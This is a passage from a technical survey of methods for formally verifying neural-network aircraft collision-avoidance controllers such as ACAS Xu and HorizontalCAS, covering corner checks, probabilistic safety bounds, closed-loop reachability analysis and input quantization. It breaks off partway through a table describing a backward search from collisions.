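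The team ran its proofs on the 304,000 boxes with both speeds fixed, and in 87% of them the corners all agree. DeepPoly bounds all the boxes first. It quickly proves those where the advisories' scores are far apart, but leaves those where the scores are close. These are mostly states in which ACAS Xu issues a turn advisory. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then check the remaining boxes.

Damour and colleagues applied this to the 2017 networks and to two designs of their own. One has six hidden layers of 50 units, like the 2017 networks, and the other has layers that shrink from 128 units to 16. They trained on the entire table and encouraged overfitting, since the table is the specification and there is no unseen data to generalise to. Training is hardest at close range, because the scores jump quickly from 0 to 15,000 below about 5,000 feet and the differences between advisories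 become tiny at very short range. Networks that learned all five scores matched the table better than those that learned only the best advisory.

The table below shows the results. The numbers of failed boxes are calculated by dividing the memory the paper gives for them by 24 bytes per box. Each box takes 24 bytes because it is stored as two opposite corners, each with three four-byte coordinates.

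| Networks | DeepPoly | Exact solvers | Memory for failed boxes | Failed boxes (calculated) | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 networks | 14 min | 63 h | 974 kB | about 40,600 | 13% |
| Six layers of 50 | 15 min | 48 h | 4.1 kB | about 171 | 0.06% |
| 128 units down to 16 | 16 min | 56 h | 4.0 kB | about 167 | 0.05% |

The new networks fail on roughly 240 times fewer boxes than the 2017 ones. Better training probably explains much of this, but the 2017 networks imitate an early version of the table, so some of their failures may be differences between versions. The count for the 2017 networks is also the least certain. Damour and colleagues remark that the failed boxes take about a tenth of the networks' memory. This fits the new networks, whose failed boxes take 4.1 kB against 53 kB for a single network, but not the 974 kB for the 2017 networks.

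The 24 bytes record only where a failed box is, so the safety net must also store the table's answers there. If it keeps all five scores at two bytes each for eight corners, this adds 80 bytes per box, or less where neighbouring boxes share corners. The total is under 18 kB for 171 boxes, but about 4.2 MB for 40,600 boxes, which is more than the 2.4 MB that all 45 networks occupy.

The design is attractive mainly because regulators have already accepted the table, so the fallback needs no new argument about neural networks. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* arranges the evidence for ACAS Xu as an assurance case, a structured argument for a safety claim. In slides, Pagetti (2023) still presents the safety net as the backup wherever the networks copy the table badly.

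### Testing the corners and the fixed speeds

Using the corners is exact if the system reads the table by taking the nearest grid point, as Irfan and colleagues say ACAS sXu does. Every point in a box is nearest to one of its corners, so the table can give only the corners' advisories there. Using the corners is not exact if the system interpolates. Suppose the lowest score wins and, along one input, advisories A, B and C score 0, 10 and 4 at the left corner and 10, 0 and 4 at the right. The corners advise A and B, but halfway between them the interpolated scores are 5, 5 and 4, so the system advises C. A network that correctly gave C there would violate the property.

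The property also doesn't check where in the box each advisory occurs. If the table advises strong left at one corner and strong right at another, a network could turn left at the corner where the table turns right and still satisfy the property. Such boxes are probably common at close range, because below 5,000 feet the table advises strong left in 38% of states and strong right in 36%. Along the boundary between the two advisories, their scores are nearly equal, so the wrong turn is only slightly worse there. But a box's corners can be far apart. With bearings 9 degrees apart, as on an evenly spaced grid of 41 values, neighbouring corners at 5,000 feet are 785 feet apart, more than the 500 feet that define a near collision. Damour and colleagues claim that their system's output is guaranteed to be exactly the table's, but the proof gives a weaker guarantee in the 13% of boxes with mixed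 corners.

Fixing the speeds leaves a bigger gap. The team argues that slower aircraft get similar advisories, but that argument does not cover faster ones, and the networks accept intruders at nearly three times the fixed speed. A controller that looks up boxes by distance, bearing and heading alone would use the network for such an intruder in any box that passed at the fixed speeds.

Extending the list to all speeds at $\tau = 0$ means checking 36.784 million boxes and using 40 bytes to record the location of each one that fails. If boxes fail at the same rate as before, the newer networks would have about 21,000 failures, which take 0.8 MB. The 2017 networks would have about 4.9 million, which take 196 MB, well over the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues thought would fit on existing equipment. The fallback is therefore practical only for a network that already copies the table closely.

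### Keeping every possible advisory

Another approach is to accept that several advisories are possible in a cell and work out how much harm the worst of them could do. Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) did this in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, using VerticalCAS networks with four inputs: the altitude difference, the two vertical speeds and the time until horizontal separation is lost.

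Their program follows the usual loop of checking and splitting. The verifier ReluVal lists the advisories possible in each cell, and the program splits any cell that has more than one, down to a minimum size. The new cells need checking only for the advisories on their parent's list. Splitting every input in half produces 16 pieces each time. The team's "informed" method first runs the network at the cell's corners. If the advisories there differ, a boundary must cross the cell, so the program splits it without calling ReluVal, and only along the inputs where neighbouring corners differ.

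| Method | Intruder's vertical speed fixed | All four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimated) |
| Adaptive, every input halved | 21.9 s | 2,500 s |
| Adaptive, informed by corners | 5.5 s | 656 s |

On one processor core, the informed method was about 43 times as fast as the uniform grid with the intruder's speed fixed and 24 times as fast with all four inputs. The number of corners doubles with each input, so the advantage would shrink for controllers with many more inputs. With the intruder's speed fixed, the informed method left 340,000 cells, compared with 236 million in a uniform grid of the smallest cell size. The timings probably used a larger minimum cell size than these counts did, since 236 million cells in 235.5 seconds would mean about one microsecond per cell, much faster than ReluVal normally runs.

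The second stage computes an upper bound $P(c)$ on the probability that an encounter starting anywhere in cell $c$ ends in a near collision:

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(c,a)} P(c')$$

Here $A_c$ is the list of possible advisories, $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th way the aircraft may accelerate during the next second, and $C_i(c,a)$ is the set of cells the aircraft could then reach from any point of $c$. Cells inside the collision region have probability 1. The formula uses the worst possible advisory and, for each acceleration, the worst reachable cell.

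For example, suppose three accelerations have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After a climb advisory, the worst cells for these accelerations have bounds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, so their weighted average is 0.031. After a descent advisory, the bounds are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.20, and the average is 0.062. If the network can give either advisory in the current cell, the cell's bound is 0.062, even if the network advises a descent in only a tiny part of it.

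Both maxima make the bound too high. To lower it, the program splits more cells during the calculation, first where the reachable cells differ widely in risk, then where the possible advisories do. The next table gives the bound 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second.

| Cells the program splits | Final cells | Time on 5 cores | Highest bound |
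|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with several advisories, before the calculation | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also those whose reachable cells differ in risk by over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, by over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also those whose advisories differ in risk by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

With boundary splitting alone, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Nearly all the improvement comes from tracking the motion more finely. Further splitting at the decision boundaries took four times as long and lowered the bound by only 12%, so in this system boundary cells with two advisories are not the main obstacle to a useful guarantee.

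For all four inputs, the calculation took about ten days on nine cores and gave a highest bound of 0.0605 on the probability of collision. This is an upper limit for the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are descending fast, rather than an estimate of the collision rate. It also assumes a pilot who usually has a 20% chance of accelerating against the advisory. Where Sydney Katz and colleagues compared the bounds with simulations and with the lookup table, the bounds were higher but followed the same pattern. The guarantee depends on the assumed probabilities, which no verifier can check. A more rigorous method drops the probabilities and tracks every reachable state, again with several advisories per cell.

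### Reporting what remains unresolved

A verifier that stops early can still give three numbers: the share of the domain where the property holds, the share where it fails, and the share that is unresolved. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute these for inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution. Their boxes meet only at their faces, which have probability zero, so the program can add up the boxes' probabilities without counting anything twice:

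$$\sum_{\text{proved}} P(\text{box}) \;\le\; P(\text{property holds}) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{violating}} P(\text{box})$$

A violating box is one in which the property fails at every point. The two limits differ by the total probability of the unresolved boxes.

The program always works on the unresolved box with the highest probability. It runs the network on sample points in the box, keeps mostly those whose outputs lie near the limit of the property, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree repeatedly splits the box at whichever value best separates high outputs from low ones, so the cuts tend to follow the boundary. CROWN, a bound-propagation method, then tests each new box.

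Li, Chen and colleagues applied this to nine ACAS Xu networks. They call the property rule 2 but describe it as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the best choice, whereas the 2017 rule forbids it from being the worst. The table shows four of the nine networks, with values calculated from the published limits.

| Network | Holds | Fails | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 98.47% | none found | 1.53% |
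| 2-2 | 92.41% | 0.84% | 6.75% |
| 3-1 | 92.33% | 2.79% | 4.87% |
| 3-7 | 92.36% | 0.01% | 7.63% |

The runs took 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor. Plain branch and bound, always cutting the longest side, did not finish any of the nine within two hours.

The unresolved share is as high as 7.63% because the program stops when no unresolved box has a probability above $10^{-5}$. This limits the probability of each box but not their total, and at least 7,600 such boxes must make up the 7.63%. In network 1-6, no box fails throughout, but any unresolved box could contain a violation, so the property may or may not hold. The unresolved share also grows with the number of inputs. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and a cut-off of $10^{-3}$, it ranged from 8% to 65%.

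Irfan and colleagues instead report the share of the sampled volume that the proved boxes cover. This share was 99.66% in the median sXu network, above 95% in 41 of the 45 networks, and 67.03% in the worst. These figures leave out two parts of the domain. First, each box encloses only table points with the same advisory, so the boxes miss the strips along the table's decision boundaries, where disagreement is most likely. Second, the networks take the intruder's position as $x$ and $y$ coordinates, so Irfan and colleagues replaced each curved sector of distance and bearing with a straight-edged shape inside it. This ensures that every counterexample is real, but it leaves slivers unchecked. For a sector 9 degrees wide at the table's outer limit of 36,656 feet, the sliver is up to 113 feet deep.

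Volume is also a poor measure of danger. In the ACAS Xu domain, distances under 500 feet make up 0.8% of the range, so a proof covering 99% of the domain could leave out every state in which the aircraft are about to collide. This is a realistic worry, because the hard cells in the French study lay mostly where the system orders a turn. A useful report would give the three shares separately for each band of distance, or weight the cells by how often real encounters pass through them.

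The unresolved share would disappear if a program could measure the violating region exactly. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, studies this as the problem of counting unsafe inputs. He develops an exact algorithm, an approximate one, and methods for listing the safe regions with a probabilistic guarantee. Counting is at least as hard as ordinary verification, because a count of zero proves the network safe. A program that uses only boxes can finish an exact count only if the inputs are rounded to finitely many values, since no finite set of boxes fits a sloping boundary exactly.

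### Retraining on the failures

The failed cells also show where the network needs more training. The simplest method is to take points from those cells, label them with the advisories that the table or the safe region requires, and train on them with extra weight. Sydney Katz and colleagues suggest using their results to find regions where the network needs adjustment. One of their early runs exposed an error in how they had generated the networks. Marzari's reinforcement learning methods turn unsafe states met in training into new safety properties, each covering a small area around one of those states, and merge similar properties, so they do not rely on a fixed list of hand-written rules.

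Evidence that retraining can lead to a complete proof comes mostly from simpler problems, such as the car-following controller that Teuber and colleagues repaired and then proved safe except at very small gaps. For collision avoidance, the closest evidence is the French study by Damour and colleagues, in which the number of failed boxes fell from about 40,600 to about 170. They achieved this by training new networks on the whole table, not by feeding the failed boxes back into the old ones.

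Retraining can move a decision boundary but not remove it. Because every weight affects many cells, correcting one cell can also cause a failure in another. Any change to the weights therefore invalidates the old proofs, and the verifier has to run again on the whole domain. DeepPoly is much faster than the exact solvers, so engineers could use its count of unproved boxes to guide several rounds of retraining, and run the exact solvers only on the final network.

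## Can proved cells be linked into a proof about whole encounters?

An aircraft can collide even when a complete cover shows that every single decision satisfies a property. Suppose an intruder is head-on and 20 seconds away, and the ownship flies at 200 feet per second. Either a left or a right turn would avoid it, so a property that requires a strong turn allows either direction. An ownship that turns left at 3 degrees per second for all 20 seconds moves about 1,900 feet sideways. If it instead alternates left and right turns every second, each of its 20 decisions satisfies the property, but its heading swings between 0 and 3 degrees and it moves only about 105 feet sideways, far less than the 500 feet that would avoid a near collision.

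The safe-region properties described earlier avoid this problem by including the later motion in each decision's condition, but they cover only climbs and descents. For turns, researchers follow every possible encounter forward in time. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for both of their open systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They consider rules like the ten for ACAS Xu only sanity checks.

### Marking every cell an encounter can enter

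The method starts with the cells of a cover. For each cell, the verifier ReluVal lists the advisories that the network can give anywhere inside it. A cell on a decision boundary has several, and the method assumes that the network could give any of them at any point of the cell. A second program then follows the encounters:

```
reached = all cells where an encounter can begin
repeat, once for each second:
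    next = cells where a new intruder can appear
    for each cell C in reached:
        for each advisory A on C's list:
            over-estimate where the aircraft can be one second after A
            add every cell that this region touches to next
    if next contains a near-collision cell:  stop, not proved
    if next is the same set as reached:      stop, proved for all later time
    reached = next
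```

For VerticalCAS, encounters can begin in any cell with 40 seconds left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The program also adds, every second, the cells with the greatest height differences, because an intruder could appear from above or below at any time.

Over-estimating the motion takes only a few inequalities. Let $h$ be the intruder's height relative to the ownship, $v$ the ownship's vertical speed and $a$ its acceleration. With the intruder in level flight, one second later

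$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{a}{2}, \qquad v' = v + a$$

The program bounds $h'$ and $v'$ by substituting the extreme values of $h$, $v$ and $a$. It also bounds $2h' + v'$, which equals $2h - v$ because the acceleration cancels. This third bound removes corners of the $(h', v')$ box that no state can reach.

For example, take a cell with heights from 400 to 410 feet and vertical speeds from 0 to 2 feet per second, and an advisory that makes the ownship accelerate downward at 12.2 feet per second squared. After one second, the height difference is between 404.1 and 416.1 feet and the vertical speed is between −12.2 and −10.2 feet per second. If all cells are 10 feet by 2 feet per second, this region touches four of them, so the program marks all four, which together cover four times the area that the aircraft can reach.

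The calculation can prove safety for unlimited time because each new set depends only on the one before it. Once the countdown reaches zero it stays there, so the same networks and rules of motion apply every second. If the new set then equals the old one, every later set will be the same. The aircraft may keep moving from cell to cell, but they stay within the marked cells, none of which is a near collision. The set might instead cycle through several versions, which would also prove safety if none of them contained a near-collision cell. In Julian and Kochenderfer's experiments, the set always stopped changing.

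### Results for climbs and descents

After ReluVal had listed the advisories for every VerticalCAS cell, Julian and Kochenderfer still had to choose limits on the aircraft's acceleration. The lookup table comes from a probabilistic model that allows a small risk of collision, but the forward method fails if any collision is possible. They therefore started with narrower limits: up to 3 feet per second squared in either direction under clear of conflict, exactly 12.2 for an ordinary climb or descent, and exactly 13.4 for a strengthened one. They then added slack to every limit until the proof failed.

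| Slack (ft/s²) | Least height difference when horizontal separation is lost (ft) | Least height difference once the set stops changing (ft) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | proved |
| 1 | 375 | 530 | proved |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | proved |
| 3 | 200 | 510 | proved |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | proved |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | proved |
| 6 | 12 | – | not proved |

With no slack, the set stopped changing 29 seconds after the aircraft lost horizontal separation. Those extra seconds matter because the intruder might be flying in the same direction at the same speed. The two aircraft would then stay close horizontally and need vertical separation indefinitely.

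A slack of 4 covers every acceleration that the table's own model allows after a climb or descent advisory, such as 8.33 to 16.2 feet per second squared for an ordinary climb. After "clear of conflict", the table's model allows the pilot up to 10.7 feet per second squared in either direction, but the proof allows only 8, even at a slack of 5. The proof therefore does not cover a pilot who accelerates harder than that without an advisory.

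The proof also assumed that the pilot responds at once. To model a three-second delay, Julian and Kochenderfer let the ownship follow any of the last three advisories, and the program then marked many near-collision cells as reachable because the advisories could reverse repeatedly. If the intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent, but a pilot still following an older advisory may climb past the intruder. The network then advises a climb, but by now the pilot may be descending. They fixed this with a rule outside the network. Whenever the system would reverse direction a second time, it continues the previous advisory instead. With this rule and the same delay, no near-collision cell was reachable.

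### Results for turns

Turns are harder to bound because the intruder's position is measured relative to the ownship's heading, so the axes rotate whenever the ownship turns. Bounds in distance and bearing were very loose, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained the HorizontalCAS networks on the intruder's $x$ and $y$ coordinates. The calculation first moves both aircraft, then rotates the axes to the ownship's new heading. It bounds each term of the formulas separately and adds up the bounds.

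With exact turn rates and an intruder that never turns, the analysis proved a separation of 1,046 feet. The set stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft lost vertical separation.

This proof tolerated much less error than the one for climbs, and even a slight slack in the turn rates made a near collision reachable. Much of this sensitivity is geometric, since an error in the ownship's heading shifts the intruder's relative position in proportion to its distance. A slack of 0.2 degrees per second leaves the heading uncertain by 0.4 degrees after one second, which is about 35 feet for an intruder 5,000 feet away. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts in the table and retrained the networks. The new networks started turns earlier and avoided near collisions with a slack of 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often.

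The analysis assumes a strong turn of 3.5 degrees per second, but the HorizontalCAS table averages 3. The slack of 0.2 covers only 3.3 to 3.7, so unless the printed 3.5 is a mistake, the proof does not cover a pilot who turns at the table's average rate.

Two other tests failed. In the equal-speed test, the over-estimates let the intruder move closer each second than it really could, until it reached the ownship. Julian and Kochenderfer note that the method cannot prove safety against an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the ownship, because such an intruder could chase the ownship into a collision. The other test used cells enlarged for a 5% sensor error. Many of these cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory, so the network could keep reversing until the aircraft met, as in the head-on example. Julian and Kochenderfer suggested penalising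 reversals more heavily in the table or applying the rule that had worked for pilot delay, but tested neither.

They also asked how close an intruder can be when the system first reacts to it. This matters when there are several intruders, since avoiding one may delay the response to another. They excluded starting positions inside a circle centred ahead of the ownship and checked whether any of the others led to a near collision. The proof succeeded with a circle of radius 6,800 feet centred 4,800 feet ahead, but failed with one of radius 6,000 feet centred 4,000 feet ahead. The network's decisions far outside the larger circle do not affect safety in this model, so a cover could use coarse cells there.

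### Networks that are not robust but still avoid collisions

Irfan and colleagues applied the method to their networks for small drones, with the ownship at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142. Their robustness test had already found places where these networks disagree with the lookup table. On their first grid, which had 6.86 million cells, the analysis reached a near-collision cell. After they divided the $x$ and $y$ ranges more finely, giving 34.6 million cells, the analysis proved the same networks safe, with at least 1,000 feet between the aircraft when vertical separation was lost.

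The two findings are compatible. A network can disagree with the table for a second or two, often near a boundary between advisories, without causing a collision. But the robustness test sampled boxes at all speeds, while the proof covers one pair of speeds, so the worst disagreements may lie at speeds the proof leaves out.

Irfan and colleagues ran the same analysis on the lookup table itself. The next table shows the separation they proved for encounters that begin at maximum distance with vertical separation already lost.

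| Slack in turn rates (°/s) | Lookup table (ft) | Networks (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| 0.1 | 1,789 | 2,545 |
| 0.2 | 1,778 | 2,438 |
| 0.3 | 541 | 993 |
| 0.4 | 485 | 922 |
| 0.5 | 460 | 820 |

At a slack of 0.4 or more, the proved minimum separation for the table falls below 500 feet, so the analysis proves the networks safe but not the table from which they learned. The true separation could be much larger than the proved minimum for either, so this does not show that the networks are safer than the table. It does weaken the objection that compressing the table into networks gives up a guarantee that the table had.

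This study also sets strong turns at 3.5 degrees per second, although the drone system's strong advisories mean 3. Only the last row, which covers rates from 3 to 4, includes the intended rate. Encounters in which the intruder starts above or below were harder to prove safe. With a slack of 0.2, the analysis proved a separation of 475 feet for the networks and 280 feet for the table, which was not enough to prove either safe.

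### What happens between two checks

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) object in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that the forward method over cells is not fully sound, because it checks the aircraft only once a second and could miss two aircraft coming too close between checks.

The objection is correct, but it changes little for the published results. The HorizontalCAS aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second, so if they are 1,046 feet apart at two successive checks, they cannot come closer than about 850 feet in between. In VerticalCAS, an acceleration of 18.4 feet per second squared, the largest allowed at a slack of 5, can bring the aircraft about 2.3 feet closer between two checks than they are at either one. The smallest height difference in that row is 101 feet, which could therefore fall below 100 between checks, so the row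 no longer counts as a proof. The row for a slack of 4 still does, because it has 13 feet to spare.

Clavière and colleagues closed the gap with validated simulation, which solves the equations of motion for a whole box of starting states at once. For each time step, it returns one box that encloses every state the aircraft pass through and a smaller box that encloses the states at the end of the step. The program checks the larger box for collisions and continues from the smaller one. ReluVal bounds the network's scores on the smaller box, and each advisory that could have the best score starts a separate branch. The model also delays each new advisory until the next second, since a real computer needs time to calculate it.

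With five advisories, the branches could multiply fivefold each second, which would give 95 trillion after 20 seconds. The program therefore keeps at most five boxes. When there are more, it takes the two closest boxes that share an advisory and replaces them with the smallest box that contains both.

Clavière and colleagues analysed five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, those used when vertical separation is already lost. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600. Each encounter begins when the intruder crosses a circle 8,000 feet from the ownship and lasts at most 20 seconds. They divided this circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet, and the intruder's possible headings on each arc into 316 slices of 0.01 radians. This gives 198,764 boxes of starting states, far fewer than the number of cells in a full cover, because the program visits only states that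 an encounter can reach. When a proof failed, the program split the starting box into eight and tried again, up to twice.

After about 12 days on a 24-core machine, the program had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The share was around 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more reliable controller when an encounter begins in an unproved state. They also suggest that the pattern may reflect weaknesses in the networks. This is plausible but uncertain, because the analysis also becomes less precise wherever several advisories are possible.

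### Why "not proved" does not mean unsafe

Each step of these methods over-estimates, and the next step starts from that over-estimate. In the example of the descending ownship, the marked cells covered four times the true region after one second. Headings also spread in HorizontalCAS, where heading cells are one degree wide. A turn at exactly 3.5 degrees per second moves a cell so that it overlaps two others, and the program marks both, even though the real range of headings is still one degree wide.

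Rotation makes boxes grow even when nothing else is uncertain. If a square region of positions rotates by 3 degrees, the new upright square needed to enclose it has sides 5.1% longer. Repeating this every second for 20 seconds makes the sides 2.7 times as long as at the start, whereas a single upright square drawn around the original region after the full 60-degree turn would be only 1.37 times as wide. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

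The extra states may include a collision that no real encounter can reach. In the drone study, for example, the same networks failed on the coarse grid and passed on the fine one. Showing that a controller is unsafe requires an actual encounter that ends in a collision, and Clavière and colleagues propose adding a search for such encounters. Bak and Tran later found some for the ACAS Xu networks by working backwards from collisions, so at least some of the cases these methods leave unproved may be dangerous.

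A better shape than a box reduces the wrapping effect. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, used star sets, which have the form

$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; A\alpha \le d \,\}$$

Here $c$ is a centre point, the $v_i$ are direction vectors, and the linear inequalities $A\alpha \le d$ limit how far the set extends along them. A rotation turns $c$ and the $v_i$ and leaves the inequalities unchanged, so it adds no error. Each affine piece of the network also maps one star set exactly onto another.

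They designed ten encounters, among them an intruder gaining from behind, one crossing from the left and a head-on approach, and analysed them with two programs, NNV and nnenum. NNV computed an over-estimate of the motion for starting positions within 100 feet of a chosen point. To save time, the team first simulated each encounter until shortly before the ownship had to react, and added the uncertainty then. When the intruder chased from behind, NNV ran out of memory unless only the sideways position was uncertain. nnenum handled starting areas of 10,000 feet by 400 feet, 100 times as large as NNV's. It splits a star set whenever several advisories are possible, and the smaller pieces need fewer splits later.

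Both programs reported all ten encounters safe. The nnenum result is weaker than a proof because the program replaces the nonlinear equations of motion with a local linear approximation, whose accuracy the team judged by comparing the results with simulations. The analyses also assume exact speeds and a decision every two seconds instead of every second, and they use the same five networks as Clavière and colleagues. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present the encounters as test cases for verification programs. The ten encounters do not cover the domain, and in nine of them both aircraft fly in roughly the same direction.

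### Cutting the encounter at any moment

The methods so far divide states at different times. Julian and Kochenderfer divide them into cells every second, which discards any record of how the aircraft reached each cell. Clavière and colleagues divide only the starting states, so a starting box that spreads widely during the encounter has to be cut very finely. CLIPPER, a program that Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, can divide states at any moment.

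CLIPPER copies the controller and the equations of motion once for each time step and joins the copies into one chain of calculations. It encloses each nonlinear part of the equations of motion between two flat surfaces, much as verifiers enclose a ReLU between two lines. It then computes linear bounds backwards through the chain, from the state at a late step to the starting state. The bound for step 20 therefore still depends on where the encounter began, which excludes some impossible combinations of positions and speeds.

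If the bounds are too loose, the program branches. It can cut the range of a state variable at the start or at any later step, or split a hidden unit in any copy of the network. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each option would improve the final bound, and picks the one with the largest estimate. After a cut at a later step, it recalculates the enclosures from that step onwards for each half. As in the loop for single cells, the property holds when every piece passes. A run that ends without a proof or a counterexample is inconclusive.

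In one test, Akinwande and colleagues allowed 96 pieces and compared cutting only the starting set with also cutting later states. Cutting later states made the final set 1.4 times smaller in volume on a steering problem and 1.7 times smaller on an attitude-control problem, but took 15% to 25% more computing time.

The 12 benchmark problems mentioned earlier come from the neural controller category of ARCH-COMP 2025, a competition for programs that verify control systems. The table lists the eight problems whose required behaviour holds. CORA is the strongest of the older programs in this comparison.

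| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER (s) | CORA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| TORA 1 (an oscillating mechanical system) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | inconclusive |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
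| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

Akinwande and colleagues credit CLIPPER with solving 10 of the 12 problems and CORA with solving eight, but those totals include problems where the required behaviour fails and a program only had to compute the reachable states. CLIPPER proved the required behaviour in six problems and CORA in five. CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because their states rotate. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes and suffers from the wrapping effect, while CORA uses shapes that can turn.

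These results come from the team's own runs, not the official competition. The competition's problems describe continuous motion, which the team replaced with a series of short straight steps so that CLIPPER could handle it. Clavière and colleagues' objection applies even more strongly here than to VerticalCAS, because the straight steps only approximate the motion.

CLIPPER would also need changes before it could analyse ACAS Xu. The controllers it analyses are single networks whose outputs steer the system directly, whereas ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the best of five scores, and that advisory determines which network runs the following second. A tiny change in a score can switch both the advisory and the next network, so the chain of calculations would have to branch at every decision.

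## Can the state be rounded so that each cell needs only one run of the network?

A cell is hard to verify when the network can give several advisories inside it, and harder still when a program follows an encounter through many such cells. Both problems disappear if the controller rounds its inputs to a fixed grid before the network runs. Every state in a cell then reaches the network as the same numbers, so a single run gives the advisory for the whole cell. However, the proof then applies to the rounded controller, which differs slightly from the original.

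### Checking a network by running it on a grid

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed this for the ACAS Xu networks. They replace the network $f$ by

$$f^q(x) = f(q(x)), \qquad q_i(x_i) = \left\lfloor \frac{x_i - b_i}{s_i} \right\rceil s_i + b_i$$

where $s_i$ is the grid spacing for input $i$, $b_i$ is an offset, and the brackets round to the nearest whole number. With a spacing of 9 degrees, for example, a bearing of 20 degrees becomes 18 degrees before the network sees it. The distance grid is uneven, so each distance goes to the nearest grid value. To check a rule, a program lists the grid points that inputs in the rule's box can round to and runs the network on each one. It needs no bounds and never returns "unknown".

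The developers withheld the original training data for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard generated a similar table by adapting the open HorizontalCAS code to include four values of each aircraft's speed. They then trained two networks for τ = 5 seconds and a previous advisory of weak right. The grid has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points.

| | 5 layers of 50 units | 7 layers of 100 units |
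|---|---|---|
| Same advisory as the table, on the grid | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal on rule 9, several cores | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Running the 60 grid points in rule 9's box, one core | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Running all 860,672 grid points, one core | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

The 60 points are too few for a full check of rule 9. The rule covers bearings down to −0.4 radians, but bearings between −0.4 and −0.393 round to −0.471, which is outside the rule's box. A full check needs at least 90 points. The run over the whole grid includes them, and its results are enough to check any number of rules.

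ReluVal took 275 times as long on the larger network as on the smaller one, while running the whole grid took about twice as long. ReluVal has to bound every hidden unit, but the grid method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any number of layers and any activation function. The grid method also avoids the floating-point problem that Katz and colleagues acknowledged in Reluplex, because engineers can run the grid with the same software and arithmetic that the aircraft uses.

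The number of inputs matters as much as before. With ten inputs of 41 values each, running the network on the whole grid would take about 190 years at the speed of the smaller network.

### What rounding does to the controller's decisions

Rounding changes nothing at the grid points. Between them, the controller acts on a state up to half a grid step away from the true one. With bearings 9 degrees apart, the error is up to 4.5 degrees, or about 390 feet sideways for an intruder 5,000 feet away. Jia and Rinard did not simulate the rounded networks, but they argue that this loss is acceptable because rounding is equivalent to reading the nearest entry of a table, which had worked well in earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues.

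Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, built the rounding into their networks before training, so that the networks learned to act on whole cells. On seven other control tasks with two to six state variables, these networks earned about as much reward as ordinary ones.

Tian and colleagues then followed each closed loop forward in time. Their program, BBReach, runs the network once per cell and over-estimates only the motion, merging neighbouring boxes to limit their number. It proved the required behaviour in all 28 test cases. Polar, which bounds the network itself, proved 24. Verisig 2.0, which also bounds the network, does not accept ReLU networks and proved 11 of the 14 cases it could handle. On a cruise-control task with six variables, moving to a larger network raised Verisig's time on one core from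 113 to 2,617 seconds, while BBReach's stayed at about 15 seconds. The tools analysed different networks, because only BBReach's had the rounding built in. A finer grid made BBReach slower. Tian and colleagues did not test BBReach on ACAS Xu.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran applied rounding to the ACAS Xu closed loop and searched backwards from collisions instead of forwards from the start of an encounter. They assume that both aircraft fly at constant speed, that the intruder never turns, and that the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly, flying straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict". These assumptions favour the system, so a collision under them is a serious failure.

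The search begins with every possible near collision. Only relative positions and headings matter, so the intruder can always be placed at the origin, flying east. The remaining possibilities are divided as follows.

| Quantity at the moment of collision | Slices |
|---|---|
| Ownship position, in 500-foot squares around the intruder | 4 |
| Ownship speed, 100 to 1,200 ft/s in steps of 100 | 11 |
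| Intruder speed, 0 to 1,200 ft/s in steps of 100 | 12 |
| Ownship heading, in steps of 1.5 degrees | 240 |
| Last advisory | 5 |
| Vertical motion: τ stays at zero, or counts down to it | 2 |

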